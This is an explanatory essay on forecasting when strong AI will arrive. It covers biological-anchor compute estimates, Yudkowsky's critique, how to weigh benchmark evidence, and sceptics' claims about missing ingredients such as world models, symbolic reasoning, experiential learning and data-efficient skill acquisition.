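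Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the computation needed to run a brain, but modern developers spend most of their effort on training. A closer comparison for training is all the computation a brain does while growing up. Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so Moravec's figure gives 10^22 operations over that period and Kurzweil's gives 10^25. A middle estimate of 10^15 operations per second gives 10^24.

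OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, ten times Moravec's lifetime figure. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay, gives estimates of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. By these estimates, GPT-4 had passed all three lifetime figures by 2023, and GPT-4.5 used ten times the highest.

None of these systems was strong AI, but whether this counts against Shorty depends on whether the milestone is measured by total computation or by size. AI passed it in 2023 by total computation, so Shorty's "few years" are nearly up. But a brain-sized network, in the largest version that forecasters use, has about 300 trillion weights, while the same essay repeats a guess of one to two trillion for GPT-5, so AI is still short on size by a factor of 150 or more. Kokotajlo's answer to a failure is to go ten times bigger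 and try again, which makes it hard to say what result would count as a refutation.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced the most careful forecast of this kind in 2020. She was forecasting "transformative AI". *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of her work, explains this as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and adds that it would probably have to be about as smart as people. She made several estimates of the computation needed to train it, each anchored to something in biology, such as a human lifetime, the size of the brain or genome, or the whole of evolution. For a brain-sized network, she also had to guess how much thinking time each training example must cover, from seconds to years.

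According to the research group Epoch AI, which reviewed the forecasts, the anchors run from 10^24 operations, the low estimate for a lifetime, to 10^52, the high estimate for evolution. Cotra weighted each anchor, then projected how much computation a project could afford each year, based on three trends: what companies would spend, how cheap chips would become, and how much less computation better methods would need. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. In 2022 she moved her personal median to 2040.

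### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach was worthless. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes his case through imaginary conversations with Moravec and later forecasters. The date of strong AI, he argues, depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have, which one can read off a graph
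- how much they know about making minds, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge, about which they know almost nothing

A forecaster who doesn't know even one of these can get the whole forecast wrong. Moravec got the first almost exactly right, but his forecast still failed. Bryan Allen's flight illustrates the third, since people by then knew enough to fly with a power source that would have been far too weak in 1809.

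The brain doesn't set a minimum for the computation strong AI needs, either. Yudkowsky estimates that it computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip performs about a billion steps in that time. He expects that people who understood intelligence could build it with less computation than a brain uses. A brain also runs on 20 watts, but building a 20-watt computer doesn't mean strong AI has arrived.

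Open Philanthropy's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that Cotra's method sets an upper limit on the date more than it predicts the date itself. If a crude and expensive route will become affordable by some year, somebody will probably have used it, or found a cheaper one, by about that year. This is a good reason to use estimates based on the brain even without a theory of intelligence. But the argument assumes the crude route would work at some price, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would level off not far above the ability he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since added heavy reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, so later gains don't show whether he was right about scaling alone.

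The defence also claims a little less than Cotra did. The *Reply* quotes her saying that the most reasonable reading of her numbers was "a rough central estimate", because she thought the reasons to expect an earlier date roughly cancelled out the reasons to expect a later one.

Yudkowsky also complained, more mischievously, that Cotra's 2020 report, which forecast strong AI in about 2050, fit Charles Platt's joke that every forecast puts it thirty years away. The *Reply* objects that the record of forecasts doesn't fit Platt's rule closely, and that people who used Cotra's report had arrived at medians from under 15 years to 40. It also argues that if strong AI comes in the 2030s, Moravec's 1988 forecast, though off by twenty-odd years, was rather good, since most people at the time would have said strong AI was nowhere in sight.

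### Where Cotra's model went wrong

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to the growth rate of *effective compute*, a measure of progress that multiplies the amount of computation by how efficiently current methods use it. His figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation and 3.0 from better methods. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one.

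Cotra predicted the boom in spending fairly well, but she expected methods to improve by only about 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not practise on the real task as they could on a benchmark. Later work found that methods improve much faster on hard, new problems than on easy ones, where people have already found the obvious savings. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

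Davidson's version, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. With Epoch's growth rates, Crox got 2030. Changing the growth rates alone moved the date by 13 years, which is a good reason not to trust the new date very far either. The forecaster Marius Hobbhahn had earlier criticized Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges.

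Strong AI has not arrived, so it is too early to call 2052 a mistake. Alexander judges the date by what forecasters believe now. The data contradict Cotra's growth rates, but only the arrival of strong AI, or its absence in the 2050s, can test the biological part of her model, which is her guesses about how much computation strong AI needs. Alexander says the extreme anchors matter little, because keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* replies that absurd inputs are a reason to doubt the rest, and mentions that over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

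The two essays also disagree about whether a new invention has already upset the trend. Yudkowsky had expected an invention whose effect nobody could express as a multiple of computing power. Alexander thinks none has appeared and that run-time reasoning, though important, was too small to qualify. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* argues that run-time reasoning was exactly what Yudkowsky meant. It says that earlier GPT models each used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4, so something besides training computation was driving progress.

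Effective compute makes this disagreement hard to settle. When someone finds a better method, forecasters convert it into the extra computation it was worth and add that to the curve, so much of the curve's smoothness comes from inventions that people had to make. The conversion only works for inventions that save computation on something machines could already do with more computation. No number of ordinary propellers would work in a vacuum, and if strong AI needs an invention that does something existing methods can't do at any scale, the curve can keep rising without reaching strong AI.

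The failure of strong AI to appear at the brain's level of computation is still some evidence against computing power as the key variable. In the discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo estimated that the computation needed for training by the lifetime route and for repeating evolution differs by about 17 factors of ten. Someone with no idea where the threshold lies might spread their belief evenly over that range, giving almost 6% to each factor. GPT-4.5 was about two factors of ten above a lifetime figure of 10^24, and methods that tripled in efficiency every year from 2020 to 2025 add another 2.4. Together these cover about a quarter of the range, and strong AI has not appeared. There is no good reason to make the spread exactly even, but on any spread that wide, this is strong evidence against a threshold at the brain's own level and only weak evidence against computing power as the key variable.

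## What evidence would tell a missing breakthrough from near arrival?

Some people think AI already has its enabling technology, and others think it is still missing. An observation is evidence for one view over the other only to the extent that the two groups would give it different odds. Both groups expect the next model to beat the last one, so neither learns much when it does.

### How much one result can show

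Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, turns this into arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks the two views equally likely. They expect a certain result with 80% probability if the in-hand view is right and 40% if an ingredient is missing, and then the result appears. The in-hand view's new probability is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%

Working with odds is quicker. The result is twice as likely if the enabling technology is already in hand, so odds of 1 to 1 (50%) become 2 to 1 (67%). Someone who started at 20% would end at 33%, so two reasonable people can see the same result and still disagree. If the result fails to appear, the person who started at 50% drops to 25%. A result that was 95% likely on both views would change neither person's estimate, however impressive it looked.

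Repeating the calculation for every benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems) would overstate the evidence. Google released Gemini 3 with results on nineteen benchmarks. Suppose six results each favour the in-hand view by 2 to 1. Multiplying them gives 64 to 1, or over 98%. That is correct only if, whichever view is true, knowing five of the results doesn't help predict the sixth, and in practice it helps a great deal.

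Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73, and still 0.68 for benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the six scores on a popular leaderboard behaved like about two independent measurements. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. If six results count as only two, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

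The overlap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which raises the correlations. The overlap also depends on the tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) needed eight factors to account for 90% of the variation across 114 benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) ranked models separately on each agent benchmark and found that the main factor explained only 25% to 33.5% of the variation. A varied set of agent tasks is therefore better evidence than another exam.

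### Six tests

The two views make different predictions about six questions.

| Question | If the in-hand view is right | If an ingredient is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does more scaling still help on tasks outside the training? | Bigger models improve on unfamiliar tasks too | Gains shrink as tasks get less like the training data |
| Do named failures shrink with scale? | Whole kinds of failure fade as models grow | The same kinds return in new examples until someone finds a new method |
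| Can the system learn a job while doing it? | Saved notes, longer memory and ordinary improvements let it keep getting better | It stays about as good as it was on its first day |
| Does it produce new ideas? | Specialists adopt concepts and questions that it originated | It solves problems that people set, by methods people already had |
| Does it complete whole projects? | Projects of weeks and then months become feasible | It succeeds mainly at self-contained tasks |
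| Does it speed up its own development? | The speed-up keeps growing and extends to choosing what to try | The speed-up levels off because people still supply the ideas |

Unfamiliar tasks are hard to find, because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so improving it raises results everywhere. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The essay suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it rise with the rest. If those scores didn't rise, strong AI might still be possible by training on nearly every kind of intellectual work, at great expense.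 But people also cope with work that nobody planned for, so the result would favour the missing-ingredient view.

A bet about image generators shows how specific failures can mislead when used as evidence. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a picture. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander predicted that slightly better language models would fix most such problems, while a reader called Vitor thought they reflected something fundamental that these systems lacked. They agreed that Alexander would win if a system got at least three of five prompts exactly right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. According to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he declared victory after three months, but outside evaluators gave him only one of the five. The best system managed two in January 2024 and all five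 by the deadline.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that the failure has gone away. He points out that developers can train on prompts that have been public for three years. Within a few minutes, he found new prompts that the winning system got wrong, such as a stage with a one-armed person and a three-headed bear.

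The bet also didn't restrict how a system could make its images. DALL-E 2 made a picture by gradually removing random noise, while the winning system produced images with the same network that handled text, so its success doesn't show that size alone was enough. A better test would use new examples, record what had changed between systems, and time how long a determined critic takes to find a mistake. If that time rose from minutes to days as models grew, it would give considerable support to the view that the enabling technology is already in hand.

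To test for learning on the job, one could compare a system's five-hundredth sales pitch for a product with its first. The example comes from the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who writes in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) that current models do everything "in their first hour on the job". But a success could support either side. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm, and predicts that human-level AI will need some evolutions of this kind. If a laboratory achieved continual learning, one camp would call it an ordinary improvement and the other would call it the missing breakthrough, so they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new method.

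A new idea from an AI system would be stronger evidence against a missing breakthrough than more solved problems. Newman observed in 2025 that models mostly solved very hard mathematics problems by recalling an obscure theorem or working through a long calculation, whereas much of a proof's value lies in the insight it gives mathematicians. Someone who thinks AI still lacks a key ingredient can accept any number of solved problems without changing their mind, especially where a computer checks the answers and the system can make thousands of attempts. They would find it much harder to explain a system originating a concept that specialists then used in their own work. Anyone judging such a case would also need to know who chose the problem and how much people had steered the system.

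Researchers usually measure progress towards whole projects by the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A longer time horizon supports the in-hand view only if the tasks resemble real projects, which don't divide neatly into parts. Newman says that writing each piece of a large program slightly improves his understanding of the rest, which sometimes makes him rethink the whole approach. An agent that discards its memory after each piece loses that understanding. Long projects also make training harder. If a model learns only whether each attempt succeeded, a month-long attempt provides one bit of information, though developers can run many attempts at once.

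How much AI speeds up its own development depends on how much of the work it leaves to people. If AI does half of a researcher's work ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it gets done about 1.8 times as fast. Even a thousandfold speed-up on that half would make the whole job just under twice as fast. Making the whole job ten times as fast requires AI to help with at least 90% of the work.

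Readers of Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* disagreed about how much AI could speed up AI research. One thought AI short of AGI might at most double the pace, because experiments need scarce computing power and only senior researchers can judge which ideas are worth a big experiment. Another thought scaling existing methods could plausibly make researchers at a leading company as productive as if they worked ten times faster, and put the chance of this happening by January 2027 at about 20%.

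Outsiders might not see strong AI approaching. Of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurements. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues also warn that companies may have to automate more research just to maintain the existing pace of progress.

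The six tests overlap, as benchmarks do. A system that can't learn on the job will probably also struggle with long projects and be less useful in AI research, so those three failures could have a single cause and shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

### How two published lists compare

Newman (2025), in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, described a slow scenario and a fast one and looked for signs that would tell them apart. By AGI he meant AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. If the fast scenario was right, he expected the public to see:

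- reasoning models that keep improving, become more reliable and help with problems that have no clear right answer
- AI that can gather what it needs from around a company, for example to draft a marketing campaign
- fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery
- wide use of agents on tasks lasting hours, including by people who aren't enthusiasts
- a larger model that improves on many fronts at once, and geometric growth in spending on data centres
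- at least one breakthrough a year as important as run-time reasoning

Newman expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Even then, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. He thought the most important sign was probably how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he left it off the list because outsiders might not be able to see it.

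Much of the list matches the six tests, but Newman was asking how many years were left rather than whether AI already had its enabling technology. He thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs even in the fast scenario. He would count a new technique for continual learning as a sign that AGI was close, but it would also support the claim that an ingredient had been missing until then. Adoption and spending depend on customers, regulators and investors as well as on what AI can do.

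Sarma and colleagues call the dispute between the in-hand and missing-ingredient views the "capability crux". They divide it into whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains lead to general intelligence. They expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, compared with $100 million to $1 billion when they wrote in early 2026. Strong results at that scale on unfamiliar problems, cause and effect, and long problems with many steps would favour the in-hand view, while performance that stayed brittle on these despite the extra computation would favour the missing-ingredient view.

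According to their review, nobody has a good way to tell real generalisation from skilful blending of training examples. One chapter lists ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to defeat memorisation, among the tests where AI remains well below expert level. Another gives a Google model's score on it as roughly 85%, with the caveat that the meaning of such scores is unclear.

The capability crux omits learning on the job. Sarma and colleagues also treat the automation of AI research mainly as evidence about how fast AI would improve after matching people at key tasks. But it is evidence about how near strong AI is too, because a system that can invent new AI methods might find a missing breakthrough itself.

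### Evidence that separates the views poorly

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint essay by forecasters who thought strong AI more likely than not within ten years and two researchers who expected slow, ordinary technological change. They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Near-maximum benchmark scores and failed bookings therefore do little to show which view is right. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none.

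A model may also score highly because it has already seen the questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 filled in a missing answer option from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time.

A single absurd mistake or brilliant answer is weak evidence because any system with millions of users will produce some of both, whether or not a breakthrough is missing. The rate of mistakes on a fixed number of new problems would be more informative.

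Investment is a better guide to how much scaling will happen than to whether scaling is enough to produce strong AI. Sarma and colleagues cite figures showing that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Companies could sensibly spend that much on AI that never becomes strong AI if it is useful enough, or if they fear falling behind a competitor.

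Experts' confidence has changed much faster than the technology. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, expectations of AGI within a few years became widespread in the AI world after the first reasoning models, then faded in the second half of 2025. In early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI. The systems became steadily more useful throughout. Confidence also varies with where experts work. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who know more about the newest systems but may have joined because they already believed in the technology.

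The lack of a theory of intelligence is consistent with both a missing breakthrough and near arrival. Steam engines worked for a century before there was a theory to explain them, while Lawson's condition, which describes what a fusion plasma must achieve to produce net energy, has not yet led to a fusion power station.

Even steady progress is weaker evidence than it seems that the field already has the technology it needs. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies won't risk new approaches until scaling the old ones stops working. If so, an ingredient could be missing, with no sign of the gap in the progress curves until shortly before someone fills it.

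### Fixing the terms in advance

Both sides can adjust their standards to suit their view. Alexander claimed his win nearly three years early on pictures that only he thought were good enough. People with the in-hand view can also class any invention as an ordinary improvement once it works. Those with the missing-ingredient view can respond to each solved problem by saying the real obstacle is something else.

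Critics who name a new gap after each advance are sometimes being honest. Newman remembers computer-graphics conferences in the 1980s and 1990s where each year's films looked realistic until the next year's had better hair or shadows. In the same way, people may not notice what a model lacks until they see a better one. But if critics can always name a new gap after seeing a result, no result can count against their view.

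Forecasters can test their expectations by naming a figure before the result is known. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of about eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 reached only about two hours, and the paper concludes that AGI before 2029 is substantially less likely than it had seemed.

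Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds that should make people revise scenarios with long timelines: AI that completes a several-week software project on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. They advise governments not to respond automatically to such thresholds, because AI has already passed many that once seemed remarkable, and people dispute what each one means. But if the thresholds are meant to settle an argument, these disputes are a reason to set the terms more carefully at the start.

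Marcus expects that clear failures like those he found in image generators will still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027, because of limits built into LLMs. Using this prediction as a test would require a definition of "easy", perhaps ten minutes' work for a person who had never seen the system, and a probability from people with the in-hand view. Suppose he puts it at 95% and they put it at 85%. If the failures are still easy to find, someone who started at even odds should move only to 53% for the missing-ingredient view, but if they are not, that person should move to 75% for the in-hand view.

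## What do sceptics say is still missing?

Sceptics have said since the 1960s that AI lacks something basic, but they have changed their minds about what it is. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked researchers who counted each new program as a step towards human-level intelligence, writing that by that standard a man climbing a tree was on his way to the Moon. Programs then followed rules that people had written, and Dreyfus thought that human skill depended on a body and on know-how that nobody could turn into rules. He was largely right about those programs. Neural networks later learned to recognise faces and speech without written rules, but a leading sceptic now argues that they don't follow rules well enough.

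John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, spent his career on the kind of program that Dreyfus attacked. But he wrote in a 2007 introduction to the field that most AI researchers thought human-level intelligence needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would be achieved.

Many researchers still held that view in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The first reasoning models were about six months old, and some respondents may not have counted them as a current approach. The survey predates the systems of 2026, and no later poll of similar size seems to have repeated the question.

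Today's sceptics have proposed at least six ingredients that AI may still lack. As Kokotajlo argued about brains and birds, a missing ingredient matters only if strong AI needs it and researchers are unlikely to find it soon.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who helped to invent the neural networks that recognise images, ran AI research at Meta for 12 years and left to found AMI. In Paris in July 2026, he said that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion, is instead building "world models", which predict what will happen next, ideally for each action that a machine might take, so that the machine can compare plans before it moves.

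LeCun has often backed this up with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, for a total of about 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as the text a large LLM trains on. But most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what it saw a second earlier, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn. Children who are blind from birth get none of this data and grow up to do every kind of intellectual work, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters. LeCun could still be right that people need some contact with the physical world, since blind children learn about objects by touch and movement.

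LeCun proposes a method called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that tried to predict a video pixel by pixel would waste most of its computation on details such as the exact movement of leaves. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that a JEPA instead turns the visible part of a picture into a list of numbers that summarises it, and uses that to predict the summary of the hidden part. The training has to prevent the network from giving every picture the same summary, which would make every prediction correct without the network learning anything about the pictures. LeCun thinks text is a poor substitute for images because people have already compressed what they know into words, so a model that predicts words mainly learns how people communicate.

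Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best reply in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that as language models and vision models grow, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though the language models learn mostly from text. A large enough LLM may therefore learn much of the structure of the visible world from descriptions.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun accept this finding but argue that predicting the next word is a wasteful way to get there. Their test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that a vision model places closest to it and the ten captions that a text model places closest to its caption, then count how many match. Their text model, which has 109 million weights, scored 18.4%. The best LLM they tested,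 a 2024 model with 72 billion weights, scored 15.4%. When they trained a network the size of their own model to predict the next word, it needed 900 million samples to reach 11.1%. Their method reached 10.9% with 21.6 million, or 42 times fewer.

The method trains a network to give two descriptions of the same scene the same summary, so the summary keeps the scene and drops the wording. A vision model trained on two photographs of each scene would drop the camera angle in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in an idealised world, the two models would learn the same summaries, except that one set might be rotated relative to the other. Word prediction pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation, which share an author and a style, so the network also uses capacity to represent style.

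The comparison with large LLMs depends on help from images. A captioning program generated two of the three texts for each image from the image itself. In a smaller experiment, removing the captioning program lowered the score from 10.7% to 6.0%. Another full-size training run, with a different setting, reached only 12.1%. In November, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) reported that a model with 109 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, beat LLMs with up to 284 billion. That makes the captions look less important, although the search for training pairs favoured those that gave the most agreement.

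Even a score of 18.4% means that fewer than two neighbours in ten match, and the small model can't answer questions or plan. More importantly, the result concerns efficiency. If word prediction produces a similar picture of the world but needs 42 times as many samples, it is inefficient but can still work, and a better method would add to effective compute. The proof also doesn't cover models that predict the results of actions, which are the kind LeCun needs for planning.

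Other researchers have tried JEPAs on things that change over time. In September 2026 a team from PhAI Labs and several universities released JEPA-Anything. It almost exactly recovered Kepler's law, which relates a planet's distance to its orbital period, from the simulated positions and speeds of planets. But according to Huxiu's report on JEPA-Anything (2026), the model's advantage over an ordinary JEPA in a fluid-flow test shrank when it predicted 50 steps ahead instead of 20. Errors build up with each step, which is a serious problem for a machine that has to plan far ahead.

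### An odd superintelligence that can't drive

In November 2026, after a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang said superintelligence was arriving. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) quotes LeCun's reply that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence ("une drôle de superintelligence"). The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) presents LeCun's remark as an answer to Elon Musk, who had said superintelligence was already here.

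Machines can drive, though. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars were giving over half a million rides a week. Waymo operates only in areas it has mapped in detail, and its staff can advise a car remotely. That month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. LeCun thinks a machine needs a world model to handle unusual situations like this.

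LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's cars needed many years of engineering and millions of miles of driving, and the system that drives them can't do mathematics. Waymo has shown that AI can drive, but not that any single AI can learn to drive as easily as a person does.

Strong AI may not need physical skills such as driving, which plenty of good mathematicians lack. The lack of a physical world model matters if it also impairs intellectual work, such as designing a machine or reading an X-ray. There is some sign that it does. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 test of questions that people find easy, most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Training on more pictures and video may fix this without a change of method.

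### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at learning general rules. A rule such as "copy whatever you are given" works for every input, including new ones. In 1998 Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong. A person would have seen the rule after a few examples. Marcus wants hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, systems, in which a neural network handles perception and guesswork while an ordinary program stores facts and applies rules exactly.

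A much larger model can fail in a similar way. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models did well with a few discs and failed completely with more, even when the instructions included the method. But the shortest solution for ten discs has 1,023 moves, and a person without pen and paper would probably lose track too. An LLM with access to a computer can write a short program that prints every move.

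That is also the best reply to Marcus. Today's agents write and run programs, and some models write mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line. Marcus argued in 2025 that models that ran code had vindicated the neuro-symbolic approach. If he is right, symbolic reasoning was missing, and developers supplied much of it by connecting LLMs to existing tools.

ARC-AGI, a series of tests by the AI researcher François Chollet, allows a more direct comparison. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a system with no neural network that searches for the shortest program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It solved 13.33%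 of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about a three-hundredth of a cent per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the winning neural network of 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, higher than either system alone. This supports Marcus's claim that the two approaches have different strengths.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are small games that are unfamiliar to the model being tested. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the model wrote out the rules of each game as logical statements and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It did this without a separate reasoning program attached. Its ability to work with symbols seems to have come from training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that somebody has to build that ability into a neural network.

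### Experience instead of human text

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs learn from the wrong thing. Animals act, see what happens and change their behaviour, whereas LLMs learn to predict what a person would write next. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said learning this way gives the model no goal in the world and no way to find out whether it was right. He thought understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

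If Sutton is right, a system that learns from people's writing should not get far beyond what people already know. The history of Go-playing programs supports him. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, only by playing against itself, and a year later it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none.

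Learning without examples is much harder outside board games. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded human games of the video game StarCraft before it played against itself for tens of thousands of years of game time. Nobody can give a model that much practice at running a hospital or a law firm. Training on human text first makes a model's early attempts good enough to learn from.

Developers already combine training on text with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which gives the model a goal and a way to find out whether it was right. A model that could only repeat what people know would not have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so human knowledge is not a strict ceiling, at least in mathematics.

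Sutton's objection still has force where no computer can check the answer. A company, for example, learns whether its strategy worked only after several years, by which time prices, competitors and staff have changed. Developers can ask people or other models to grade the strategy in advance, but then the system is learning from opinion again. Sutton also wants machines to keep learning from experience after release, which most models can't do.

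### Learning something new from little data

Chollet based his puzzles on a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill with enough data and practice. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

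For several years this was one of the strongest parts of the sceptics' case, because the puzzles were easy for people and nearly impossible for LLMs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with a system that runs offline on limited hardware, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the system earned the first Grand Prize.

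ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a harder test of the same idea. It puts the system into a game without instructions. The system has to experiment, work out the goal and then reach it, and people can solve every game.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With more memory or an agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times its earlier score |
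| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The spring scores come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the July score comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which called that score scandalous. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 could also keep its earlier reasoning, with a summary replacing the oldest parts once the record grew long. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

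NVIDIA (2026) used an elaborate agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, which raises the question of how much of the work people did for the model. Chollet rejects set-ups that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

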